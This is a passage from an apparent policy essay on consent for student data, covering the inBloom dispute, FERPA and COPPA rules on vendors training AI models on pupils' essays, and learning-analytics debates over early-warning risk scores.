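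*The Legacy of inBloom* (Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan, 2017), a study for the research institute Data & Society, gives a more detailed version of the first explanation. It draws on interviews with 18 people involved in the project or the fight over it, and found many problems on inBloom's side. Its staff answered worried parents with legal and technical explanations. The communications director of New York's education department kept asking for examples of what the system would do for a classroom teacher, and says nobody gave him enough to work with. Leadership passed from the software company Wireless Generation to a consortium, then to the Gates Foundation and finally to inBloom itself, and one technical expert considered these changes the biggest single reason for the failure. The funders also insisted on a large public launch, so inBloom could not start in a few districts and collect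 evidence that it worked.

Bulger and colleagues also blame the public's "low tolerance for risk and uncertainty". In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance, and later that year thieves stole the card details of millions of Target customers. Many parents were already angry about standardised testing and the Common Core, a set of national curriculum standards that the Gates Foundation also supported. It didn't help that Wireless Generation belonged to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation, whose British journalists had been caught hacking phones. Bulger and colleagues suspect that the reaction would have surprised even the leaders of a well-run project, which weakens the idea that better communication could have saved inBloom.

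Some of the opposition rested on errors. One false story was that vendors were paying inBloom for data. A former superintendent in Jefferson County recalled parents who were convinced the district was selling their children's records, and said of their fears, "It was not rational." Other interviewees compared the campaign against inBloom with opposition to vaccines.

The comparison annoyed Haimson, who told Education Week that the researchers had begun by assuming inBloom was revolutionary, secure and transparent, which made its opponents look irrational (Herold, 2017, *Autopsy of inBloom Sparks Old Debates About Sharing Student Data*). The education-technology writer Audrey Watters agreed with her, arguing in Hack Education (2017) that the study portrays parents as emotional and inBloom's staff as scientific, although research had largely failed to prove the benefits of the "personalised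 learning" that inBloom promised.

Parents in New York City had another reason to doubt inBloom. The city had spent over $80 million on an earlier data system, ARIS, and its auditors reported in 2012 that many teachers and principals weren't using it as intended. Wireless Generation had helped to build ARIS, and inBloom's chief product officer had worked on it. The comparison with vaccines is unfair to the parents, because vaccines have been through clinical trials and inBloom had no comparable evidence that its dashboards would help anyone learn.

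The choice of interviewees may also have affected the study. Most of the 18 had worked for inBloom, its funders, technology companies, or the states and districts that were meant to use it. Haimson was the only opposition leader among them, and none were pupils. McCormick had worked for a company with a $31 million contract on New York's data portal, and Data & Society had previously received money from the Gates Foundation. The study discloses both facts and states that no funder influenced it. None of this discredits what the interviewees say about poor management, since they were mostly criticising their own side, but the interviews are a weaker basis for judging what parents understood.

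The two sides agree about much of what happened. Bulger and colleagues conclude that nobody gave parents adequate assurances about safety and that inBloom's representatives struggled to say what individual students would gain. The two sides still disagree about who had to convince whom. "Not understanding something is not a reason for not allowing it to happen," Bulger told Education Week. That is sensible advice for legislators deciding whether to allow a technology, but a parent asked for consent can refuse because the benefit is unclear or because she dislikes the funder. She doesn't have to prove that her fears are accurate. If she is badly informed, the organisation that wants her child's data has to inform her and ask again.

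### Refusal without consent

inBloom's supporters could point to a court ruling, to a department that said it was following federal law, and to security that several outside observers praised. None of this made people accept the project. In a survey of New York school board members in December 2013, 75% opposed sending the data to inBloom and 78% thought parents should be able to opt out. Telling parents that the law did not require their permission seems to have made things worse. Bulger and colleagues found that brief assurances about legal compliance hardened opponents' view of inBloom as secretive and condescending.

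A consent form might not have saved inBloom. Jefferson County came closest to trying one. It made explanatory videos that other districts admired, had teachers speak for the project, and announced in September 2013 that parents could opt out. The project there was over by November. But the opt-out came months after the protests had begun, and the election that ended the pilot was also about a proposed tax increase, so we can't learn much from the case about how an early and genuine choice would have affected the outcome.

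The protests don't prove that the state was morally obliged to ask for consent, either. Unpopular policies can be justified, and a school may have good reason to require the use of a record system. If inBloom had only given teachers a clearer view of records their school already held, the case for doing without consent would have been fairly strong. But the same platform also opened those records to outside companies. Parents had only officials' assurances that the companies would use the records for nothing else, and some of those officials wouldn't answer parents' letters.

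Collective refusal, through state superintendents, school boards and finally a legislature, stopped inBloom. Universities put up the same kind of resistance to Turnitin's planned licence change in 2026. A single parent has little power against a school, and refusing collectively gets around that. It also means that a child doesn't have to be the only one in class without a dashboard, and that teachers don't find out which parents objected.

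But it decides for everybody, including people who would have agreed. Olga Garcia-Kaplan, a New York parent who works in data science, was worried about inBloom at first, but after looking into its purpose and security, she came to see it as a "great opportunity" to learn what the school knew about her children. Under a real opt-in system, Haimson could have refused, which the state's plan didn't allow, and Garcia-Kaplan could still have agreed, which the budget clause prevented.

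Stopping a project by campaigning also takes unusual effort. Haimson had been a parent advocate for more than twenty years, and she and her allies needed a lawsuit, public hearings and more than a year of campaigning to stop this one. By Haimson's account, they had asked for less in March 2013, when she and several others met the Carnegie vice-president who was planning inBloom's long-term governance. They requested at least one parent on its board, and the vice-president refused. A board seat would have given parents some influence over the project's terms, which is also the aim of proposals for data trusts, whereas the campaign could only try to stop the project.

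### Were pupils better protected afterwards?

By early 2017, more than 400 bills on student data privacy had come before state legislatures, and Bulger and colleagues credit the inBloom dispute with prompting them. More than 300 organisations had signed an industry pledge on responsible practice. These were gains, though bills do not always become law and the pledge had no enforcement mandate.

The records largely stayed with private companies. When inBloom closed, PowerSchool, a student record system then owned by the publisher Pearson, already held information on roughly 13 million American schoolchildren, more than the total number in inBloom's nine states. New York's ban stops the state education department from giving student records to an intermediary like inBloom, but it does not stop districts from sending the same records directly to vendors. Most of the state's districts were already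 buying software from outside companies for purposes ranging from timetables to special education.

Bulger and colleagues found that schools moved towards buying closed, proprietary systems piecemeal. inBloom had published its code and tested its ideas in public, so opponents could see what they were objecting to. Companies could learn from its fate that it was safer to develop products in private. In an announcement reposted in *Assessing the Legacy of inBloom* (Blogs and Badges, 2017), Bulger says that most current platforms would fail the checklist critics applied to inBloom, because they are not open about how they use data and leave security problems unresolved. Parents can't refuse a system they haven't heard of, and they are unlikely to campaign against it.

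It is harder to say whether inBloom would have been safer. Its supporters insist that its security was better than most districts', and Breslin accepted a sworn statement from the department that it could be. According to Newsday, the parents who sued argued that a breach of the existing system would stay within one district or region, while a breach of inBloom could expose the whole state. Both claims could be true, since one large, well-protected database may be breached less often but expose more records when it is.

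inBloom closed before anyone could test this. PowerSchool, by then under different owners, did suffer a breach in December 2024, when an intruder with a stolen login copied the records of tens of millions of students, including some Social Security numbers and medical information. The parents had been right to worry about one company holding so many districts' records, but stopping inBloom had not prevented it.

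## When does United States law require consent for training on student data?

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 requires a parent's signed consent before a school discloses a pupil's records, but it has enough exceptions that most school vendors never need that consent. New York's education department said that its plan to send records to inBloom complied with FERPA, and nobody stopped the transfer on FERPA grounds. Whether the exceptions cover training an AI model depends mainly on what the model is for and whether anyone could still identify the pupil from the data. COPPA applies to companies that collect data online from children under 13. Since April 2026, these companies have had to get separate consent before giving children's data to others to train AI.

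### Which schools and which records

FERPA sets conditions on funding from programmes run by the U.S. Department of Education. It applies to any school, district or university that receives these funds, even through students' federal grants. If one part of a university receives them, the law covers the whole university. It does not cover private schools that take no such funds, or tutoring companies that sell directly to families. Its duties mostly fall on schools rather than their vendors, and a school has to impose conditions on the companies it uses.

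The regulations in the U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA* define an education record as recorded information that relates directly to a student and that the school, or a party acting for it, maintains. Handwriting, video and computer files count. A teacher's private notes don't count if she shows them to no one but a substitute.

Essays probably count as education records, although the Supreme Court has left some room for argument. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), the court ruled that grades pupils gave one another's papers and called out in class were not yet education records, because nobody was maintaining them as a registrar maintains files. Cole (2021), in the Congressional Research Service report *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*, notes that the court declined to decide whether FERPA protects the grades on assignments that pupils have handed in. Essays stored under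 pupils' names in a feedback tool's database look much more like a registrar's files than a paper on a classmate's desk. It shouldn't matter that a pupil typed the essay into the tool herself, since the definition of education records includes those a company keeps on the school's behalf.

### Who has to sign

A parent must provide "a signed and dated written consent" before a school discloses identifiable information from these records, according to the regulation reproduced in EdLaw's *Disclosure conditions, the school-official exception, and redisclosure*. The consent must specify the records, state the purpose of the disclosure, and identify the recipient or kind of recipient. It can be electronic if the form authenticates the person giving consent. A pupil clicking "I Agree" before submitting homework falls well short of these requirements.

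A school also may not require parents to waive FERPA's protections as a condition of enrolling their child, according to a 2017 letter from the Department to an online charter school in Pennsylvania.

The right to consent passes from parent to student when the student turns 18 or enrols in a college or university, whichever comes first. A 16-year-old taking a degree therefore decides for herself, while federal law leaves the decision to the parents of a 17-year-old in high school. Schools may give students more rights than FERPA does, but they don't have to consult a student whose parents still hold the right to consent.

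### How a vendor becomes a school official

Under the school official exception, a school can, without consent, share student records with its own teachers and other officials who have a legitimate educational interest in them. In 2008, the Department of Education amended its regulations to extend the exception to contractors, consultants and volunteers (Federal Register, *Family Educational Rights and Privacy*, 2008). Nearly all classroom software depends on this exception.

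To qualify, a company must do a job for which the school would otherwise use employees, be under the school's direct control in how it uses and keeps the records, and follow FERPA's limits on using the records and passing them on. Neither the statute nor the regulations mention online software, but under the Department's guidance, a software company can meet these conditions.

Cole explains that, in practice, a contract can be enough to give a school "direct control" over a vendor, even if nobody at the school supervises it. The Department thinks that a website's terms of service are sometimes enough too. This is a loose standard of control, since the vendor usually writes those terms. In *Logged In, Left Behind* (2026), a law-journal article about FERPA and classroom AI, Clarke objects that one clause in a contract can make a commercial AI platform a school official, with little oversight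 afterwards.

The limit on reuse is stricter. A company may use the records only for the purposes for which the school disclosed them, and it generally may not pass on identifiable information without consent. Cole reads this as generally ruling out selling the records or reusing them for another purpose. A vendor that receives essays to comment on them can't decide on its own to use them for something else.

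Parents aren't well placed to notice if a company trains on their children's records. Each year the school must publish its criteria for deciding who counts as a school official, which can include companies, but it doesn't have to name them. Schools must also keep a log of who has received a pupil's records, and parents may inspect it, but the log doesn't have to include disclosures to school officials. A mother who asks who has received her son's essays could therefore get a log that meets the legal requirements but omits a company that has all of them.

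### Studies, audits and yearbook photographs

Three other exceptions could matter for training. The first lets schools give records to organisations conducting studies on their behalf to develop predictive tests, administer student aid or "improve instruction". A written agreement must set the study's purpose, scope and duration, and the organisation must destroy the identifiable information when it is no longer needed for the study. A vendor might argue that training a better AI tutor improves instruction, but a company developing a product to sell would have trouble showing that the study was for the schools.

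In a February letter to university presidents, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) described this exception as "narrowly construed" and found, on a preliminary analysis, that the National Study of Learning, Voting, and Engagement doesn't appear to meet it. The study, run at Tufts University, uses enrolment records from more than 1,000 institutions to measure how many students vote. If that doesn't count as a study to "improve instruction", product development by a software company is unlikely to count either. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a feedback tool has at least some connection to teaching.

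The audit exception lets education authorities give records to an authorised representative, which can be a company, to audit or evaluate publicly supported education programmes. A state could use it to evaluate whether the feedback tool improves pupils' writing. The evaluator would have to use the records only for that evaluation and then destroy them, so the exception does not allow the vendor to train on them.

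Schools may also disclose "directory information", meaning details whose release people would not generally consider harmful, such as names, addresses, photographs, sports and awards. The school must first announce what it treats as directory information and give parents time to opt out, so it can treat silence as agreement. The exception exists for things like yearbooks and honour rolls, and it would be very hard to apply to essays.

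FERPA's limits on reusing and sharing records don't apply to directory information, which can include photographs. A school can restrict its disclosures to particular recipients or purposes. If it gives class photographs to a company without such restrictions, FERPA doesn't prevent the company from training a facial recognition system on them. A parent who overlooked the school's notice, and so didn't opt out, would have permitted this without knowing it.

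### De-identified essays

The exemption most useful to an AI developer covers de-identified data. Once a school or vendor has removed everything that identifies a student, it can release the records to anyone, for any purpose, without consent.

The standard is stricter than Clarke's description of it as removing a list of direct identifiers. The regulations also cover indirect identifiers, such as place of birth, and anything else that would let a reasonable person in the school community, without personal knowledge of the circumstances, identify the student with reasonable certainty. Whoever releases the data must also consider what earlier releases and other available information would reveal. The regulations list voiceprints and handwriting as examples of biometric records, so a company that scans handwritten essays or records tutoring sessions may have to do much more than delete names.

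But the vendor that wants to use the essays may be the only one to decide whether it can. A party that has received records may judge for itself whether it has de-identified them properly, and neither the Department nor the school has to check unless the party's contract with the school requires it.

The Department's guidance on the subject dates from February 2014. As Cole summarises it, companies may disclose the data that their software collects about how pupils use it, such as how long they take over a task, if they first remove whatever identifies the pupils. That works reasonably well for a table of times, but essays are harder because the identifying details are in the writing. If a pupil writes that her father ran the only bakery in town until he went to prison in March, removing her name won't hide her identity from the bakery's customers. A vendor with 60,000 essays a year would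 have to find every passage like this. Even careful removal can fail when somebody combines the data with other sources.

The Department's letter about the voting study makes the exemption look less certain than its wording suggests. The National Student Clearinghouse, which holds enrolment records for universities, matched them with voting records and removed the identifiers before sending the files to Tufts. The Department still objected, mainly because the matching combined directory information with other data, such as race and sex, while the names were still attached. Debevoise's *Recent Developments Relating to Voting Initiatives on Campuses* (2026), a law firm's note for universities, points out that the Department didn't answer the argument that FERPA doesn't apply because the data is de-identified. According to CIRCLE's *Update on the U.S. Department of Education Review of NSLVE*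 (2026), Tufts had already sent "a detailed response, with documentation" on 20 February, and it paused its reports three days later at the Department's request.

Under the Department's reasoning, an AI vendor that removed the names from student essays before training on them would also need a legal basis for handling the named essays to do so. That would narrow the exemption considerably. But the letter is preliminary, doesn't mention AI, and came out of a political dispute about voter registration on campus. I expect most vendors' lawyers to keep relying on the regulation.

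### The feedback tool under FERPA

The district with the essay-feedback tool doesn't need signed consent for service use. It would otherwise pay teachers to comment on essays, so the vendor counts as a school official if it has a suitable contract. A teacher who pastes the same essays into a chatbot from her personal account can breach FERPA because she has no such contract.

FERPA requires a parent's signed consent before a vendor uses identifiable student essays to train a general-purpose model. The vendor can't claim to be doing work the district would otherwise employ people to do, because no district would employ people to build a chatbot for the general public. Putting permission in the contract wouldn't change this. If the vendor sends the identifiable essays to another company, it also breaks FERPA's rule against passing them on. If the vendor has properly de-identified the essays,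 FERPA doesn't require consent.

The rules are least clear on product improvement. A vendor can argue that a district which built its own feedback tool would have its staff improve it, and that a contract can make improvement one of the purposes of disclosing student data. The obvious objection is that a district wouldn't pay its staff to improve software for every other district in the country. Model terms of service that the Department's technical assistance centre published in 2015 give the vendor some support, because they accept the use of student data to improve the services under the agreement, and of de-identified data to develop products. But the terms are recommendations, written well before vendors were fine-tuning language models on essays.

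Repairing a fault that makes the tool misread this district's essays is probably allowed. Fine-tuning a model on identifiable essays and supplying it to all the vendor's customers is legally doubtful, and using the essays to build a different product would be very hard to defend. A district could avoid the doubt by asking parents for consent or by forbidding such training in its contract.

FERPA therefore makes consent depend largely on whether someone could recognise the pupil. That makes sense if the pupil is worried that strangers will read about her father. It doesn't help a pupil who objects to doing unpaid work for an AI company, because her objection still applies after the vendor removes her name.

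### A million signatures

There is a good practical case for FERPA's exceptions. Clarke reports that a typical American school district relies on thousands of software applications. If a district with 10,000 pupils used only 100 applications and needed a signature for each pupil for each one, it would need a million signatures. Some parents would refuse and many more would forget. Their children couldn't log in to the maths program or would be missing from the bus list, and teachers would have to run a second system for them. The children who lost out would often be those whose parents work nights or don't read English, and few of those parents would have objected.

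Consent on this scale wouldn't mean much either, because a parent who has to sign 100 forms will stop reading them. It makes more sense for the school to choose its software carefully and take responsibility for the choice, as it does with textbooks and bus companies.

This argument depends on the school needing the vendor to have the data. Like the argument from compulsory schooling, it therefore covers commenting on an essay but not training on it afterwards. A missing signature would also do much less harm for training, since the vendor would lose a few training examples and the pupil would lose nothing. The district could ask each family for consent once, or once for each kind of training, instead of 100 times.

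Vendors can reply that a tool trained only on essays by children whose families return consent forms may work worse for other children. That is a reasonable concern about product improvement, though vendors can also address it by trying harder to reach the other families or by paying people to write essays. It is a weak reason to let a general-purpose chatbot train on pupils' work without asking. The practical case for the exceptions justifies using student data only to provide the service and perhaps for some routine maintenance.

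### What happens when someone breaks the rules

A parent who thinks a school has broken FERPA can complain to the Department's Student Privacy Policy Office within 180 days of the violation, or of the date she knew or should have known about it. If the office agrees, it tells the school what to change and gives it time to comply voluntarily. The Department can withhold payments, issue a cease-and-desist order or end the school's eligibility for funds only if the school still doesn't comply.

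According to Clarke, as of 2025 the Department of Education had never imposed a financial penalty for a FERPA violation. This may be because losing federal funds would be a disaster for most schools and their pupils.

Outside companies face a separate sanction. If a company improperly passes on identifiable records, the school that supplied them must deny it access to such records for at least five years. The ban covers only that school, so a vendor with hundreds of districts might lose one customer. The sanction may not cover unauthorised training, because a vendor that trains its own model on the essays has misused them but hasn't necessarily passed them to anybody.

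Families can't sue under FERPA. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), a former student sued his university for telling state officials about an allegation of sexual misconduct against him. The Supreme Court ruled that FERPA's rules on disclosure "create no personal rights to enforce" under the main federal civil rights statute, because Congress wrote them as instructions about which schools should get funding. A parent who discovers that a vendor has trained on her child's essays can complain to the Department of Education, but she can't use FERPA to seek damages or a court order to stop it.

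That leaves enforcement to one office in a department that the president wants to close. A March 2025 executive order told the education secretary to take steps towards closure as far as the law permits. The office has still been busy, mostly with gender identity. *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (Cole and Donley, 2026) records that the U.S. Department of Education issued guidance in March 2025 indicating that schools violate FERPA if their policies forbid telling parents about a student's gender identity. The department then opened several investigations. *Trump Administration Cracks Down on School Districts Secretly “Transitioning” Students* reports that the department announced in January 2026 that California's education department had broken the law, and that the federal department has worked with the Justice Department on enforcement against a Maryland district.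 *School Districts in Five States Face Probes Into Hiding Gender Information* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that it opened investigations into five more districts in November.

On 2 December 2026, the Justice Department supported this reading of the law in a legal opinion that schools must give parents gender identity records on request (Lumpkin, 2026, *Justice Department says schools must share gender identity records with parents*). The opinion isn't binding, but it guides the rest of the federal government.

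These cases concern what schools keep from parents, rather than what schools and vendors do with records without asking parents, which is the issue in training. They do show that the office can act quickly and against large targets. The voting study investigation is the closest the office has recently come to the question of training, because it concerns data that left the universities. The office already has the power to demand information from companies that receive records without consent, so it could ask those vendors what they train on.

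### Children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) binds companies. An online service aimed at children under 13, or one that knows it is collecting their data, must tell parents what it does with the data and get verifiable consent before it collects, uses or discloses a child's personal information. Parents can also see what kinds of data the company has collected, have the data deleted and forbid further use. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the law. In 2023 it took the classroom platform Edmodo to court, and the resulting order required the company to delete models as well as data.

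Schools often consent in place of parents. Under the Commission's long-standing guidance, they can do so if the company uses the data for the school's educational purposes and for no other commercial purpose. The school can therefore consent to the feedback tool for its 11-year-olds. It presumably can't consent to the vendor using their essays to train a general-purpose chatbot, because that is another commercial purpose.

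In January 2024 the Commission proposed adding school consent to its regulations. A school could have authorised a company to use student data to improve the service the school had chosen, but not to develop a different one. FERPA's guidance lacks a distinction like this. In late 2024 the Department of Education said it intended to amend FERPA's regulations, including those on disclosures to third parties without consent. The Commission left school consent out of its final rule to avoid a conflict with those amendments. According to a summary by the law firm DWT (2025), the Commission promised to "monitor and weigh future developments" before deciding what to do. The Department's list of amendments to FERPA's regulations still ends in 2011, and the changes the Commission is waiting for may never be made.

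The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) requires separate parental consent before a company discloses a child's personal information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Commission explains that a disclosure is integral if it is necessary to provide what the consumer asked for, and that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply.

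The Commission explained that consent must be freely given, informed and specific, and that the parent must give it through a separate action from agreeing to the service. Consent obtained through misleading or coercive design doesn't count. The company must tell parents which third parties, or which kinds, will receive the data and why. It also can't deny a child access because her parent refuses the disclosure, a position the Commission has held since 1999. Industry groups objected that a separate request would fatigue parents, and one commenter warned that it would hinder independent research. The Commission kept the requirement but let companies ask at sign-up or later.

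If the vendor of an essay-feedback tool wants to send identifiable essays by pupils under 13 to an AI developer for training, United States law requires it to ask parents for consent to this separately from consent to the service. A pupil can keep using the tool if her parent refuses. The law doesn't give the pupil a say, and it has some large gaps.

Separate consent is required only for disclosure to third parties, so a vendor doesn't need it to train its own model. The vendor still needs consent to use the data, but that consent can be bundled with consent to the service, and it may come from a school. It is again unclear whether a school's consent covers improving the tool, now that the 2024 proposal is on hold. The separate consent requirement also doesn't apply to de-identified essays, because the rule defines disclosure as releasing personal information in identifiable form. COPPA stops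 protecting a pupil when she turns 13, five years before she can give or refuse consent for herself under FERPA.

### Proposals in Congress and elsewhere

Clarke proposes that Congress forbid vendors with school official status to train commercial AI models on student data, and let the Federal Trade Commission enforce the ban. She would also require anyone who de-identifies student data to assess the risk that someone could re-identify it. The ban would protect pupils more than another consent form would, since it wouldn't depend on parents reading anything. Congress would also need to define "commercial AI model" clearly enough to determine whether the feedback tool counts as one. Some states, including California, already regulate school vendors directly.

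The Senate's Learning Innovation and Family Empowerment (LIFE) with AI Act takes a milder approach. According to the Senate HELP Committee's summary, the bill would let parents see parts of a school's software contracts before the school signs them. It would expand FERPA's definition of education records and let people opt out of directory information within minutes, at any time of year. Schools with better consent systems could earn a "Golden Seal of Excellence in Student Data Privacy". The government would keep a public list of vendors that break the privacy requirements, and each vendor would stay on it for five years.

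The federal list might matter most, because every district in the country could consult it before buying. At present, a vendor caught passing on records risks losing access only at the school that supplied them. Parents would also see contracts early, which New York's parents couldn't do with inBloom, but they wouldn't gain the right to refuse them.

The bill's summary includes only one consent requirement for AI training. Companies, such as yearbook publishers, would need a parent's permission before using student photographs to train facial recognition. This would close the gap left by the directory information exception. The summary includes no such requirement for student essays.

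## Must a university ask before it analyses student data?

FERPA rarely requires an American university to ask for consent before it analyses its own students' records. People who work on learning analytics, the collection and analysis of data about learners to understand and improve learning, have debated for more than a decade whether universities should ask anyway. They mostly had dropout predictions in mind rather than chatbots, but fitting a predictive model to old records is a simple kind of training. Some of them have made a careful case for doing it without consent.

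### A score out of 100

*Beyond Compliance* (Varadaraju and Vijayakumar, 2026) describes a hypothetical but typical early-warning system for first-year courses. Every week it combines data from attendance records, the gradebook and the learning management system (the website where students find readings and hand in work), then gives each student a risk score from 0 to 100. The score rises if a student has not logged in for seven days, has missed two assignments, has attended less than 75% of classes, or has an average below 70%. A student who scores 60 or more appears on an adviser's dashboard, and the adviser is expected to write to the student within 48 hours.

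If each of the four is worth 25 points, a student needs three of them to appear on the dashboard. If somebody lowers the threshold to 40, two are enough, and the adviser may have far more people to write to. Varadaraju and Vijayakumar use this change of threshold to argue that a university should decide in advance who may alter the score. The score can also be wrong. A student who downloads her readings and works on a train looks idle, and so does one who shares a laptop with her brother.

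Their framework, LEAGUE, sets out six headings for reviewing such systems: lawfulness, equity, agency, governance, utility and ethics by design. Under agency, students should get a notice in plain language, have access to their own information and be able to contest a mistaken alert, but the framework doesn't require that they be able to refuse the score. A university could follow the whole checklist without asking for anyone's consent. The framework is untested, as its authors acknowledge, so nobody knows whether it helps universities make better decisions.

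### Jones's switches

Jones wants students to have more say than this. He follows the legal scholar Alan Westin in defining privacy as people's right to decide when, how and how far others learn about them. On this view, a student keeps her privacy if she tells her tutor that she has fallen behind, but loses some of it if he learns the same thing from her log-ins.

Losing control can also change how students behave. Some libraries track who uses their resources so that they can intervene when a student uses them too little. Jones points out that students may use the library more to get rid of the attention, without learning anything extra.

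He doesn't think universities should need consent before collecting identifiable data. He calls such a requirement "untenable" because a university has to know who its students are to teach them and run its systems. He wants students to control where the data goes next.

His model is a web standard from the early 2000s called the Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P. A website published its privacy policy in a form that software could read, and a user set her preferences once, in her browser. The browser compared the policy with her preferences and, if they conflicted, warned her, blocked the site's cookies and prompted her to choose what to do.

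Universities already have much of what they would need for something similar. Students sign in to most systems with a single account, which links their data to them. Jones proposes attaching each student's privacy choices to that account and making the connected systems apply them. Students would make these choices on a dashboard, with a switch for each use of their data and short labels modelled on nutrition labels. They would also get a message whenever the university wanted to use their data in a new way. A student could, for example, let her instructor see her activity in the learning management system without her IP address. She could also stop advisers from seeing how often she visits the library, and the university's data warehouse would withhold that information.

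Norway's schools and universities share a national login system, Feide, which has an added layer called Connect. When students start using an outside service through Connect, they agree to specific uses of their data. If they later opt out, the service is told to delete any data that identifies them.

P3P itself failed. Major web companies, including Google, found ways around users' settings, Microsoft's browser never fully supported the standard, and companies had little reason to respect preferences they were free to ignore. A university is better placed to enforce students' choices, because it runs many of its own systems and can write those choices into its contracts with vendors.

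The university would also set the rules, though. In Jones's design, administrators can choose the defaults, turn some switches off and nudge students towards the choice the administrators prefer, as long as they justify it. A university that believed in its early-warning score would presumably leave scoring on by default, and most students would never change the setting. This opt-out system with good explanations would be much better than what most students have now, but it gives them less control than Jones's account of privacy seems to call for. He presents the design as a concept and says its efficacy is unknown.

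### Why choices may not be enough

Prinsloo and Slade (2015), in *Student privacy self-management*, doubt that individual choices can protect students, however well a university presents those choices. They draw on the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who argues that people deal with too many organisations to manage their privacy with each one. People also can't foresee what their data will reveal in combination. A student may not mind the university knowing when she logs in or when she enters her hall of residence, but together those records could show that she has stopped sleeping. People's answers also depend on how someone asks, since many keep the default.

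Prinsloo and Slade also examined the terms of three large providers of free online courses. Coursera's ran to 5,965 words and FutureLearn's to 8,565, with edX's in between. None of the three let users opt out of data collection. Users could turn off cookies, but each provider warned that the service might then work less well. Under its terms, edX owned students' forum posts in perpetuity. This would presumably allow it to train a language model on them, a use few students can have expected in 2014.

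Prinsloo and Slade give the institution most of the responsibility because it has nearly all the power. It should write terms that people can understand, let students see their data and correct conclusions drawn from it, and send complaints to a neutral ombudsperson. In their later article on vulnerability, they also reject simple paternalism. They want universities to reduce students' vulnerability while giving students more say in how their data is used.

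They are less clear about what should happen when a student doesn't answer. In the 2015 paper, they say that silence shouldn't count as agreement, and they endorse the view that an organisation should collect nothing until it has a definite answer. Yet they also call the surveillance of students a "necessary and crucial tool" within the university's duty of care, and they suggest presumed consent as a possible compromise. These views are hard to reconcile in the case of the early-warning score. A student who has stopped logging in has probably also ignored the email asking for permission to analyse her data. If the university treats her silence as a refusal, it won't score her, although she is the sort of student its duty of care is meant to help.

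### A duty to use the data

Some people conclude that a university that can foresee a student's failure must act on that knowledge. According to *New Vistas on Responsible Learning Analytics*, an article in the field's main journal, ethical guidance on learning analytics mostly covers procedures for managing data and gives less attention to the duty to act.

The case for a duty to act is strong when a student's risk score has reached 75 by the fourth week. She has paid or borrowed a lot of money for the course, the university has good reason to think she will fail it, and sending her an email takes almost no effort. If a lecturer noticed that a student had stopped attending his seminar and did nothing, few people would think that respect for her privacy justified his inaction.

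But the duty depends on the score being reasonably accurate and on the university having help to offer. An adviser with 400 names on her dashboard and 48 hours to contact them can do little more than send a form letter. Some students who learn that a computer has predicted they will fail may believe it.

A duty to act on what the university knows is also different from a duty to find out as much as possible. The gradebook already shows missing assignments, because somebody has to mark students' work. Jones describes a bracelet, developed with money from the Gates Foundation, that measures electrical activity in a student's nervous system to show teachers how engaged she is. The bracelet might improve the predictions, but a university doesn't neglect its students by not making them wear one.

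### Analysis first, consent later

In *A Data Protection Framework for Learning Analytics*, Cormack (2016) applies consent and the duty to help at different stages rather than choosing between them. He was the chief regulatory adviser of Jisc, a non-profit that provides digital services to British universities and colleges, and he based his framework on European data protection law.

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is only one of six. It can also use data when this is necessary for a contract with the person, to comply with a legal obligation, to protect someone's vital interests, or to carry out a public task. The sixth basis is the legitimate interests of the organisation or someone else, unless the person's own interests and rights override them. No basis ranks above the others. Cormack wrote before the GDPR took effect in 2018,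 but the directive it replaced had the same six bases.

He thinks consent is a poor basis for analysis because a university has to ask for it too early. When students enrol, nobody knows which patterns the analysis will find, so the university can't tell them what they are agreeing to. Consent isn't informed if the university describes the uses vaguely, but to describe them precisely it has to guess the results in advance, and then it can't use anything it didn't expect. Jisc's *Consent for learning analytics*, a guide for institutions that draws on Cormack's advice, describes this as freezing the permitted activities at the moment of asking. Students who enrolled in different years might also have agreed to different things, so the university would have to handle their records separately.

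Requiring consent would also distort the results. Universities often use learning analytics to help students who have lost interest, and these students are unlikely to opt in. A model fitted to the records of keen students would be unreliable for the others.

Cormack's most interesting objection is that relying on consent holds the university to too low a standard. Once students have agreed, the discussion is about whether their consent covers a new analysis. The university should also ask whether the analysis is inaccurate or discriminatory, and whether anyone should do it at all.

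He therefore separates analysis, which looks for patterns across many students, from intervention, which applies a pattern to one of them. The legal basis for analysis is the university's legitimate interests. The university has to tell students what it is doing, show that the analysis serves a legitimate purpose and that no less intrusive method would work, and then weigh its interest against any harm to them. It must stop if it can't protect them adequately. A student can object because of her particular circumstances. The GDPR strengthened this right, so the university must now show compelling grounds for continuing.

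Suppose a university wants to know whether students do better in one module if they have taken another one first. It has to link each student's results across modules, so it can't use fully anonymous data. But the analysts don't need to know who anyone is, so the university can replace names with codes and keep the key somewhere else, preferably under someone else's control. If the pattern is clear, the university can make the earlier module compulsory for future students. It may not use the analysts' data to make decisions about the individual students in it unless those students have specifically authorised this. It should also avoid analysing very small groups, in which people are easy to recognise. Cormack cites a suggested minimum of twenty.

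Intervention is meant to affect a particular student, so Cormack would normally have the university ask for that student's consent first. By then the university knows what it has found and what it is offering, and can explain both. The student chooses between personalised help and the standard course, a choice that Jisc's *Learning Analytics and the GDPR* calls "personal/vanilla". It is more plausible that her consent is freely given because the standard course is still a proper course, and she can refuse help without much of a penalty.

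This solves the problem of timing for analysis, but only partly for the early-warning score. The university can use coded records from earlier years to work out which signs tend to precede failure. But it has to score current students by name to know which of them to approach, and a student who gets an email asking whether she would like help can already tell that something is wrong. Jisc gives a tutor's message to a student who seems likely to fail as an example of an intervention that needs explicit consent. It suggests that students either opt in beforehand on a web form or refuse help when someone offers it. Many of the students who have stopped paying attention won't fill in the form. If the university waits until it offers help, it will have scored and contacted the student before she has any say.

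I don't think a friendly email needs prior consent, any more than a lecturer needs permission to ask an absent student how she is. Asking first matters more when the consequences are serious. Jones mentions advising systems that stop students from registering for courses once they stray from a set path. Students should have a real choice about that and a chance to contest it.

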